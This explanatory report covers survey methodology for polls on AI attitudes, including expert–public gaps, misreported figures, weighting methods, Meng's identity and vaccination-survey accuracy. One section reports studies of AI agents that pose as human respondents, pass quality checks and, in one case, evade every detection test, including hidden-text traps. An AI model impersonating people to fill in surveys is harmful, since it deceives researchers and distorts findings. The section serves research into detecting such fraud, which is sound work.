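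The experts also differ from the public in racial and ethnic makeup. Half of the experts who responded were Asian, and Asian adults were the most positive group in Pew's public survey, with 24% mainly excited and 28% mainly concerned. If the public sample had the experts' mix of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, about 18% would be mainly excited and 39% mainly concerned, and the gap in concern would shrink from 36 points to 24. This calculation is rough, because many of the experts may be recent immigrants whose views differ from those of other Asian adults in the country. But it suggests that part of the gap reflects who goes into AI rather than what they learn there.

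### Could an AI system have experiences?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a paired survey on whether AI could ever perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The team emailed 10,550 authors drawn at random from ESPAI's 2023 list, and 9,407 of the emails arrived. Of the recipients, 582 answered at least the first question and 502 finished. The team told invitees that the survey was about AI but not which aspect, so interest in machine consciousness can't have drawn people in.

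The team recruited the public sample through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for paid studies. The team filled quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation and kept 825 US adults. The experts and the public both answered between 8 and 30 May 2024.

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI systems already have subjective experience | 1% | 5% |
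| Median chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Median chance that AI never will | 10% | 25% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% agree | 41% agree |
| Governments should regulate such systems now | 41% agree | 66% agree |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agree | 85% agree |

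The team found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' timelines, but that doesn't prove that they agree. About half of the respondents gave a probability for 2100, and the mean was 61% among researchers and 58% among the public. Allowing for chance in samples of that size, the researchers' mean could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points lower than the public's to 9 points higher. Even a 9-point gap would be small compared with the disagreement within each group, where the standard deviation was about 35 points.

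Forecasts of what AI will be able to do show a different pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a comparison in which LEAP's experts and the American public agreed on only 9% of forecasts about AI's capabilities. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Perhaps neither group has much evidence about machine experience, so both fall back on round numbers and distant dates.

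The policy answers do differ, but the two sampling frames make the difference harder to interpret. ESPAI's list covers authors worldwide, whereas everyone in the public sample lived in the United States. Some of the 24-point gap over whether developers should never build such systems may therefore reflect nationality rather than expertise. Pew avoided this problem by surveying only experts in the United States.

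Prolific's volunteers probably bias the comparison the other way. They spend time online, and Americans who spend time online tend to worry less about AI, so a random sample of the public might have been even more cautious and the gap wider. Each respondent saw only seven of the fourteen policy statements, which leaves about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public per statement.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert on this subject. Most respondents in both groups rated expertise in technical AI research, in neuroscience and psychology, and in AI ethics as very or extremely important for judging whether an AI system has experiences. The survey drew its experts from machine learning conferences and journals, so they mainly cover technical AI research. The paper recommends also surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists.

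### Recruiting both halves through networks

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a much smaller comparison. Loakman and Lin recruited through email lists at the University of Sheffield, social media and contacts in industry. To reach more of the public, they also posted on Reddit and on SurveySwap, a site whose users fill in one another's questionnaires, and they encouraged everyone to pass the survey on. They collected 336 responses in 2025 and analysed those of 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry staff who work on AI, and 212 members of the public. They dropped practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5.

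Loakman and Lin criticise Pew's survey as centred on the United States and claim that its standing panel caused "a substantial response bias". Their own survey is more international, though 60% to 70% of the respondents were in Europe. But Pew's panel is a random sample that Pew can check against the census. Loakman and Lin recruited openly, so their survey has no response rate and no population to weight to. The largest group in their "public" sample, 30%, worked in technology outside AI.

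Both teams asked about AI's long-term impact:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's experts | 56% | 15% |
| Loakman and Lin's practitioners | 33% | 51% |
| Pew's public | 17% | 35% |
| Loakman and Lin's public | 10% | 77% |

In both studies, the public was more pessimistic than the experts. But Loakman and Lin's practitioners were more often negative than Pew's public (51% vs. 35%), and also more often positive (33% vs. 17%). A reader who compared only these two groups could wrongly conclude that experts are more likely than the public to expect harm.

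Some of the difference in level comes from the questions. Pew asked about the United States over 20 years, and half of the public chose either "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". Loakman and Lin asked about society over about ten years, on a five-point scale with labels only at the ends. The two surveys were also a year apart.

Recruitment probably accounts for some of the rest. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on publicly available data without explicit consent, compared with 31% of practitioners. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of researchers and the British public, 20% of the public would let companies train on any publicly available data. Mentioning consent would lower support, but the difference between 20% and 4% also fits a Loakman and Lin sample with many people who already resented AI companies. That survey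 had only 76 practitioners, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 11 points, so it is better evidence of the direction of the gap between practitioners and the public than of its size.

### How 73% of experts became "tech practitioners"

*Attitude Toward AI Use*, an article from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants, reports that 73% of "US tech practitioners" expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. It gives the source as "HAI's AI Perceptions Gap Survey 2026".

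The figures come from Pew's 2024 surveys. All three pairs in the accountants' article match Pew's results exactly, including 69% and 21% for the economy and 84% and 44% for medical care. Stanford HAI republished them in its 2026 report, with a note crediting Pew's 2024 surveys, but the article wrongly attributes the polling to Stanford HAI and dates it to 2026.

"Tech practitioners" is also the wrong label for Pew's experts. Pew's list included ethicists, policy speakers and social scientists, and only about a fifth of respondents worked for private companies. Company staff were more positive than university staff about AI's impact on the country (63% to 55%), so a survey of actual tech practitioners might well have produced a figure above 73%. Pew put the question behind the 73% figure to a random half of its experts (484 people), so the figure represents about 350 people.

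The same article states that the gap between optimism in the industry and scepticism among the public is larger in the United States than in any other country. Stanford HAI had compared topics within the United States and written that the gaps were largest on the future of work. Pew's expert survey covered only the United States, so its results can't show how the gap there compares with gaps in other countries.

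Other retellings changed the question. Pew had asked about *how people do their jobs*, but Stanford HAI's own highlights introduce the 73% with "On jobs alone", and PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* says experts believe AI will be beneficial for jobs. When Pew asked the same experts about the number of jobs, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more. PC Gamer did report that Pew had collected the data in 2024, and how it had defined an expert, which the accountants' article left out.

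The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* combined answers to two different Pew questions as if they came from one report. It compared the 10% of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI with the 56% of experts who expected AI to be good for the country, a gap of 46 points. The 10% comes from a Pew survey of June 2025, months after the experts had answered. When experts and the public answered the same question in the same year, the gap was 36 points for excitement and 39 for AI's impact on the country.

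## What weighting can correct, and how it has performed in tests

Pollsters report weighting the answers to match the population in nearly every public poll about AI. They use several methods, and researchers have tested the results on questions whose answers they could check against official records.

### Making a sample match the census

*Post-stratification* is the simplest method. The pollster divides the population into groups, usually called cells, and weights each respondent by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In a survey of 1,000 adults about AI, for example, the cells could be men and women with and without a degree, if official figures show the size of each group.

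| Group | Per 1,000 adults in the country | Respondents | Weight | Excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 140 | 350 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Men without | 360 | 250 | 1.44 | 30% |
| Women with a degree | 160 | 200 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Women without | 340 | 200 | 1.70 | 20% |

Weighting lowers the estimated share of people excited about AI from 38.5% to 30.8%, mainly because male graduates, the most enthusiastic group, make up 35% of respondents but only 14% of the population.

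Post-stratification requires a population total for every combination of traits. A pollster may know the share of graduates from a census and the share of Republicans from another survey, but not the share of people who are both. *Raking* requires only the separate total for each trait. As Pew Research Center explains, the pollster adjusts the weights until the proportions of men and women are right, then does the same for education, which slightly changes the proportions of men and women, and repeats the steps until both traits match their targets. In the example, the targets are 500 men and 300 graduates.

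| Weighted count after | Men with a degree | Men without | Women with a degree | Women without | All men | All graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 350 | 250 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 550 |
| Adjusting sex | 292 | 208 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 542 |
| Adjusting education | 162 | 318 | 138 | 382 | 480 | 300 |
| Adjusting sex again | 168 | 332 | 133 | 367 | 500 | 301 |
| Further rounds | 168 | 332 | 132 | 368 | 500 | 300 |

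Raking gives 31.4%, close to the 30.8% from post-stratification. The raked sample has the right numbers of men and graduates, but it still contains 168 male graduates where the population has 140, because raking doesn't use the population's number of male graduates. YouGov, a polling company with its own volunteer panel, argues that this can be disastrous when the traits are related and the sample is badly out of balance. For example, it says, minority respondents tend to be well educated, so raking on race and education separately often leaves minorities in the weighted sample with more education, on average, than everyone else.

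### Estimating who answers, or what people would say

*Propensity weighting* uses each person's chance of being in the sample. In a random survey the pollster knows this chance and can divide by it, as with the adult who shares a home with three others. For volunteers the pollster has to estimate it. Pew has done so by combining volunteers' records with a set of records that represents the whole population, then fitting a model that predicts from a person's traits which set the record came from. A volunteer with an 80% predicted chance of belonging to the population set gets a weight of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and one with a 20% chance gets 0.25.

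*Matching* uses the same two files. The pollster draws a random sample of, say, 1,500 records from the population file, finds the most similar volunteer for each, and discards the other volunteers.

Pollsters use *multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) when they want to weight on many traits at once. Two sexes, six age groups, five levels of education and nine regions make 540 cells, so a survey of 1,000 people averages fewer than two respondents per cell. MRP replaces the average answer in each cell with a prediction from a statistical model and weights the predictions by the census count of each cell.

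The model's predictions draw on similar cells. Suppose four people in a cell answer, and three of them are excited about AI. Their average is 75%, but people of that age, sex and education elsewhere suggest 30%. If real cells typically lie about 10 points from such a prediction, the weight on the cell's own answers is roughly

n / (n + 21)

where n is the number of respondents in the cell and 21 is the variance of a single answer (0.3 × 0.7) divided by the variance between cells (0.1²). With four respondents the weight is 0.16, so the estimate is 37%. With 400 it would be 0.95, and the estimate would be 73%.

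### The assumption that all these methods share

All of these methods assume, as Ipsos's credibility interval does, that within each weighting group the people who answer hold the same opinions, on average, as those who don't. Nobody can check this from the survey itself. If it is true, the young men or graduates who respond can stand in for the rest, however few they are.

In the example with men, women and degrees, suppose that people who are excited about AI are 1.5 times as likely to answer as others in all four cells. The selection formula from the start of the report then gives a true share of excited people of 23.4%. The raw figure was 15 points too high, and post-stratification removed about half of that error. Dividing the sample more finely by sex and education would not remove the other half.

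A trait is therefore useful for weighting only if it is related both to answering the survey and to the opinion in question. Month of birth is related to neither, so weighting on it would change nothing. Internet use, which Pew weights on, is probably related to both in surveys about AI. If people who rarely go online make up 20% of adults but only 5% of the sample, and 65% of them are concerned about AI compared with 50% of everyone else, weighting on internet use would raise the concerned share from 50.8% to 53%. How often people use AI might be an even better trait, but a pollster can weight on it only where a reliable survey has already measured it.

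### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting makes an estimate depend more on some people than on others, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one. The formula, with w for each person's weight, is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the post-stratified example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,280, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 divided by 1,280, or 781. This raises the margin of sampling error from 3.1 points to 3.5. Pew reported a margin of 1.6 points for the 5,410 Americans it surveyed in 2024, which corresponds to an effective sample of roughly 3,750.

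A single extreme weight can reduce a survey's precision more than hundreds of moderate ones. If 999 respondents have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 30, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 558, and that one person's answer can move a result by almost 3 percentage points. Pollsters usually cap the largest weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable.

Like the margin of sampling error, the effective sample size accounts only for chance.

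### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a formula for the whole error of a survey average, whatever caused it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion (0.5 when people split evenly, less when they mostly agree), and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between holding the opinion and having answered. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly and requires no assumptions.

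If 15% of the researchers on a list answer a survey and 40% of everyone on the list holds some view, the square root is 2.38 and σ is 0.49, so a correlation of 0.05 between answering and holding the view shifts the result by about 6 percentage points. If 1,000 people volunteer for a survey in a country of 250 million adults, half of whom hold the view, f is 0.000004 and the square root is 500, so a correlation of only 0.0005 shifts the result by about 12 points.

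Random sampling works because it keeps ρ very small. In a random draw from N people, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or about 0.00006 for 250 million people. A correlation of 0.0005 is about eight times that, but still far too small to notice by looking at the people involved.

The identity also gives an effective sample size that accounts for bias, approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ². For the 1,000 volunteers it is 16, so a random sample of 16 people would typically have been as accurate. For the invented institute at the start of the report, where 300 of the 2,000 invited authors answered and the result was 15 points too high, it is 8.

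Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election and estimated that answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have measured support for Donald Trump no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. He warned that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", because a larger sample narrows the margin of error around an estimate that may be far off.

The identity can look more damning for volunteer surveys than it is. An error of 12.5 points on an even split means that people who hold the view were 1.67 times as likely to join the sample as others. In a survey that 15% of a list answered, the same ratio would cause the same error, but ρ would be 0.105 instead of 0.0005. For a given ratio, a larger population makes ρ smaller and the square root larger, and the two cancel out, so the error doesn't grow. The ratio is easier to judge than ρ, since most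 people have some sense of whether "1.67 times as likely" is plausible but none of whether 0.0005 is.

The identity can't correct a survey either. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that ρ can't be calculated from the sample alone, because the sample contains only people who answered. Researchers can calculate ρ only when they already know the true figure.

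### Vaccination surveys against official records

Such a figure exists for COVID-19 vaccination because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American online surveys with the official count of adults who had received at least one dose.

| | Facebook survey | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
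|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 a wave | about 1,000 a wave |
| Source of respondents | Facebook users | Random sample of households with a known phone or email contact | Panel recruited by post from random addresses |
| Weighted on education | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points too high | 14 points too high | 4 points |

In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. The small Axios-Ipsos survey's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

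The lack of an education weight seems to explain only a small part of the Facebook survey's error. People with at most a high school education were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the survey's weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. If the vaccination rates that the Household Pulse found for each level of education are right, this imbalance added only about 3 points to the survey's estimate in late March. That month the survey overstated vaccination in the states by about 16 points on average.

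The Household Pulse drew its households at random and did weight on education, yet its error was almost as large. Before weighting, 14% of its respondents had no more than a high school education, so the weighting made each of them count nearly three times. This helps only if people with that level of education who answer a Census Bureau email are as likely to have had the vaccine as those who ignore it, and the result suggests they were not. The weights were also so uneven that they cut the effective sample size from 75,000 to about 16,000, without visibly improving the final figure's accuracy.

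Axios-Ipsos needed little weighting because it started with a better sample. Before weighting, 35% of its respondents had a high school education or less, and its panel provided tablets and internet access to people who had none. Bradley and colleagues took its small design effect of 1.1 to 1.2 as a sign that careful recruitment contributed more to its accuracy than weighting did.

Researchers behind the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Meng's ρ also reflects errors unrelated to sampling, and that a rising ρ need not mean the sample is getting worse. They had designed the survey to compare places and track changes, not to estimate a single national percentage.

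A simple calculation supports part of this. If vaccinated people were always twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people, the survey would report 9.5% vaccinated when the true figure was 5%, and 67% when it was 50%. The error would grow from 4.5 points to 17, much as it did between January and May 2021, even though recruitment never changed. But the survey would also show a rise of 57 points when the true rise was 45, which weakens the claim that it was suited to following trends. A yearly survey of AI use or AI anxiety whose sample leans one way would distort a fast change in the same way.

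Results from other countries were no better. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the global version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 answers, overstated first doses by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth as large was 14 points too high. The error in an online sample of Indians was more than twice that in an online sample of Americans, which is a reason to be more suspicious of online results about AI from India than from the United States. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points, with most surveys too high. Conscientious people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to answer surveys, and censuses don't measure conscientiousness, so weights based on census data can't adjust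 for it directly.

### Opt-in panels against government statistics

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested weighting methods on more than 30,000 interviews from three volunteer panels. It compared the answers, which covered everyday facts, with 24 figures from large government surveys. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting, and the best method reduced it to about 6 points, a reduction of about 30%.

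The choice of weighting traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical faith to the usual demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while the most elaborate statistical methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3. Pew Research Center found that propensity weighting never beat raking, and that matching did worse than raking until the sample reached about 3,500 people. Increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the bias at 6.3.

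Weighting also changed estimates of opinion, not only of facts. When the researchers added the political traits to the demographic ones, estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law associated with Barack Obama, fell from 51% to 46%, from a narrow majority to a minority.

Pew's researchers left out MRP because it needs a separate model for every question, which is cumbersome in a poll on many subjects. Andrew Gelman, one of the statisticians who developed MRP, replied in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018) that complicated methods help because they let a pollster adjust for more traits at once. His argument is compatible with Pew's finding that the traits matter most, and it implies that a method can look useless when every method is tested with the same short list of traits.

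YouGov had made a related point two years earlier, after its sample outperformed eight other volunteer samples and Pew's own random panel in a Pew study. The company credited this to balancing its samples on political interest and other traits beyond demographics. It also argued that a panel recruited at random loses so many people to refusal that it is no longer a true random sample. Pew later added volunteering, religion and other traits to its own weights, so it seems to have accepted at least part of the argument.

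Random recruitment did better in the next test. In 2021 Pew Research Center asked the same questions of three randomly recruited panels and three volunteer samples, each with about 5,000 people, and weighted all six the same way. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports the results.

| | Panels recruited at random | Volunteer samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
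| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions | 1–2% | 8% |
| Voter turnout in 2020 | 8 or 9 points too high | Up to 3 points off |

The turnout row shows that random panels contain too many people who take part in civic life, and weighting on volunteering and voter registration didn't remove this bias. If these people also have firmer opinions about regulating AI, Pew's own results on that subject could be biased too.

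Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that volunteer samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points and Social Security by 15, and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. Some of this error could come from a real surplus of poorer people with time to fill in surveys. But many respondents claimed at least three of four kinds of government benefit, which is very rare in the population. Pew concluded that these people were *bogus respondents*, who click "yes" to get through the questionnaire and collect the reward.

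Verasight, a firm that sells online samples, disputes this account of the industry. Enns, Goranson and colleagues repeated Pew's test for the firm and reported better accuracy from 4,047 of its respondents. Verasight had an interest in the result, but the claim could be true, because Pew's three volunteer samples differed in accuracy, with average errors between 5.0 and 6.4 points.

### One in five young Americans

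Bogus respondents do the most damage to estimates of rare opinions. In December 2023 a poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts that The Economist said the poll "makes alarming reading". The number spread around the world. The following month, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel the same question, and 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

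If 3% is the true share, 17.5% of the young respondents must have agreed without meaning it to produce a result of 20% (0.175 + 0.825 × 0.03 ≈ 0.20). That is close to the 15% of young volunteers who said "yes" to nearly everything in Pew's test. The same 17.5% would raise a true share of 50% to 59%, which is still a large error but proportionally much smaller than the nearly sevenfold increase from 3% to 20%.

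Weighting can increase the error caused by respondents who lie about who they are. Pew suspects that some claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. In one experiment, 12% of volunteers who gave their age as under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Surveys usually have too few people from either group, so pollsters give those they have more weight, including any who lied about their age or ethnicity.

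This makes volunteer polls risky sources on extreme or unusual views about AI, such as the share of people who consider a chatbot their closest friend or who would support violence against an AI company. Roser cites the Holocaust result as an example of why he excluded volunteer polls from his comparison of American opinion on AI.

The political scientist John Sides thinks people drew too broad a conclusion from the debunked poll (*A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, 2024). He points out that volunteer polls were more accurate than random ones in the 2020 presidential election and that YouGov has one of the best records of any pollster. He argues that the effect of the sampling method depends on the subject and the group. Pew's researchers say they would have worded the question differently, since "agree or disagree" invites agreement and "is a myth" is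 ambiguous. But both polls used the same wording, so it can't account for the gap between 20% and 3%.

Elections are perhaps the most favourable test for volunteer polls. Pollsters can weight on how people voted last time, which predicts future votes very well, but they have no equally good predictor of whether someone is worried about AI.

### Answers written by AI

A newer worry is that some respondents aren't people. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported building an AI program that answers surveys coherently and like a human. It got past standard quality checks 99.8% of the time, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*. In his abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood writes of a "potentially existential threat" to online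 surveys.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood had conflated three different things: a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, a person giving a survey link to an AI agent, and agents operating within a panel and taking surveys with no human involved. They wrote that Westwood had shown only that an agent can complete a survey, not that it could maintain an account on a panel that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of the five works for Prolific, which runs such a platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

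Prolific also paid for a count of suspicious answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In earlier trials, the tool had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific keeps it private.

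Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provided independent evidence in October 2026 in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept only five that nearly all of them passed. One checked for an unnatural typing rhythm, and another hid instructions in transparent text that software reads and people don't see. Among the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with most of the others between 9% and 20%.

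These figures broadly support both sides. Prolific's failure rate was close to that of people tested in person, which is reassuring for the paired survey on AI and subjective experience, since it drew its public sample from Prolific in 2024. But the rates elsewhere are too high to ignore, even if some of the failures came from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with poor English who were filling in surveys for money.

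An agent built with advance knowledge of the tests can beat them. Zhang and colleagues let one expert develop an agent with full access to the questionnaire, and their tests never caught it. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, for a reward of $1. That makes fraud unprofitable at present, but it wouldn't stop somebody who wanted to change a poll's result rather than earn the reward. Running costs may also fall.

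Fake answers distort a result by their share of the sample multiplied by the difference between them and real ones. If fake answers are 30 points more favourable to AI than real ones, a 6% share adds 1.8 points and a 41% share adds about 12. Surveys about AI may be especially vulnerable to this distortion. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, and the average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Weighting cannot correct this distortion, because an AI agent can make up its age and education as well as its opinions.

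*Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI agents are a greater danger in surveys where an agent can sign itself up than in surveys where researchers choose the respondents, and that they pose almost no danger in face-to-face interviews. A member of a randomly selected panel could still let a chatbot answer, but nobody could enrol chatbots in large numbers.

### Reweighting experts without a census

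Surveys of AI experts have no official totals to weight to, but a team that starts from a list knows something about everyone on it, including people who don't reply.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how to use this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a separate study from the Web of Science survey mentioned earlier. They invited 112,101 preprint authors in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that AI systems had generated from the authors' own papers, and 6,749 (6%) took part. The team knew each invited person's field, years since first publication, average number of papers and citations per year, and how much of their earlier work had involved AI.

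They then estimated each person's probability of taking part, using a separate model for each field, and weighted each participant by the overall participation rate divided by that probability. If 6% take part overall, a scientist with an estimated 3% chance of taking part gets a weight of 2, and one with a 12% chance gets 0.5. To prevent extreme weights, they treated every estimate below 2% as 2%, so no weight could be much above 3. Weighting hardly changed their main results, which concerned what makes scientists willing to pursue an idea.

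The paper states the assumption openly. In its notation it is

Y ⊥ S | X

which means that the answer (Y) has nothing to do with being in the sample (S) among people with the same known traits (X). Knowing how much AI research someone has done makes this more believable than age and sex alone would, since that trait surely relates to opinions about AI. It doesn't cover a scientist who dislikes AI-generated ideas and deletes the email. The team also reweighted relationships between variables and not percentages, and relationships are often steadier. A survey that reports the share of researchers who fear a catastrophe can't assume that its figure would hold up as well.

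Researchers could do the same for the big AI surveys. AI Impacts already knows some traits of ESPAI's non-respondents, and arXiv shows the categories, dates and number of papers for each author on O'Donovan and colleagues' list.

Murphy and colleagues used ties to Effective Altruism to weight LEAP's panel, but few lists contain a trait so closely related to opinions about AI risk.

### When no such data exist

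Researchers who know nothing about their non-respondents can still do a *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the result under a range of assumptions about who did not respond. They choose a plausible range for the ratio k from the selection formula, often guided by measured differences in response rates between groups, and publish the resulting range alongside the headline result.

The range is reliable only if the assumed values of k include the true one. For the invented institute, assuming k is between two-thirds and 1.5 would give a range of 31% to 50%, which excludes the true 25% among the invited authors.

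Working backwards, as with the ESPAI figures earlier, shows how large k must be to overturn a finding. In Pew's expert survey, 56% expected AI to be good for the United States. If optimists were only 1.3 times as likely to answer as other experts, the true share would be under half. But 84% expected AI to be good for medical care, and the true share would be under half only if optimists were more than five times as likely to answer. One result can therefore be much more trustworthy than another from the same survey, even when the respondents and margin of error are the same.

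Data from the non-respondents themselves are better than either calculation. The institute could pick 100 of its 1,700 non-respondents at random and follow up with phone calls and a generous payment. Suppose 60 answer and 22% of them support the limit. Letting those 60 represent all 1,700 gives an estimate of 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 25%, with a margin of around 9 points. The 60 answers would improve accuracy more than doubling the original 300 would, as long as the 40 who still refuse aren't very different from the 60 who answered.

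### One figure for several countries

International surveys need a second set of weights to combine results across countries. In Ipsos's AI Monitor, 85% of respondents in China, 38% in the United States and 34% in Canada agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. There are at least three ways to summarise these figures.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average, each country counting equally | 52% |
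| Average, each country counting by population | 75% |
| Country median | 38% |

China has about 1.4 billion people, the United States about 340 million and Canada about 40 million, so China gets 79% of the weight in the population average. All three calculations are correct, but a headline about "people around the world" suggests population weights, which neither Ipsos nor Pew uses.

Switching to population weights would make the average more sensitive to errors in the Chinese sample. If that sample were 10 points too positive, perhaps because it came from online volunteers, the population-weighted average would be almost 8 points too high, compared with only about 3 for the equally weighted average. With 1,000 interviews in each country, population weights would also reduce the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 1,500, since the Canadian answers would hardly count. Equal weights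 limit the effect of one bad sample, but the resulting average doesn't describe any actual group of people.
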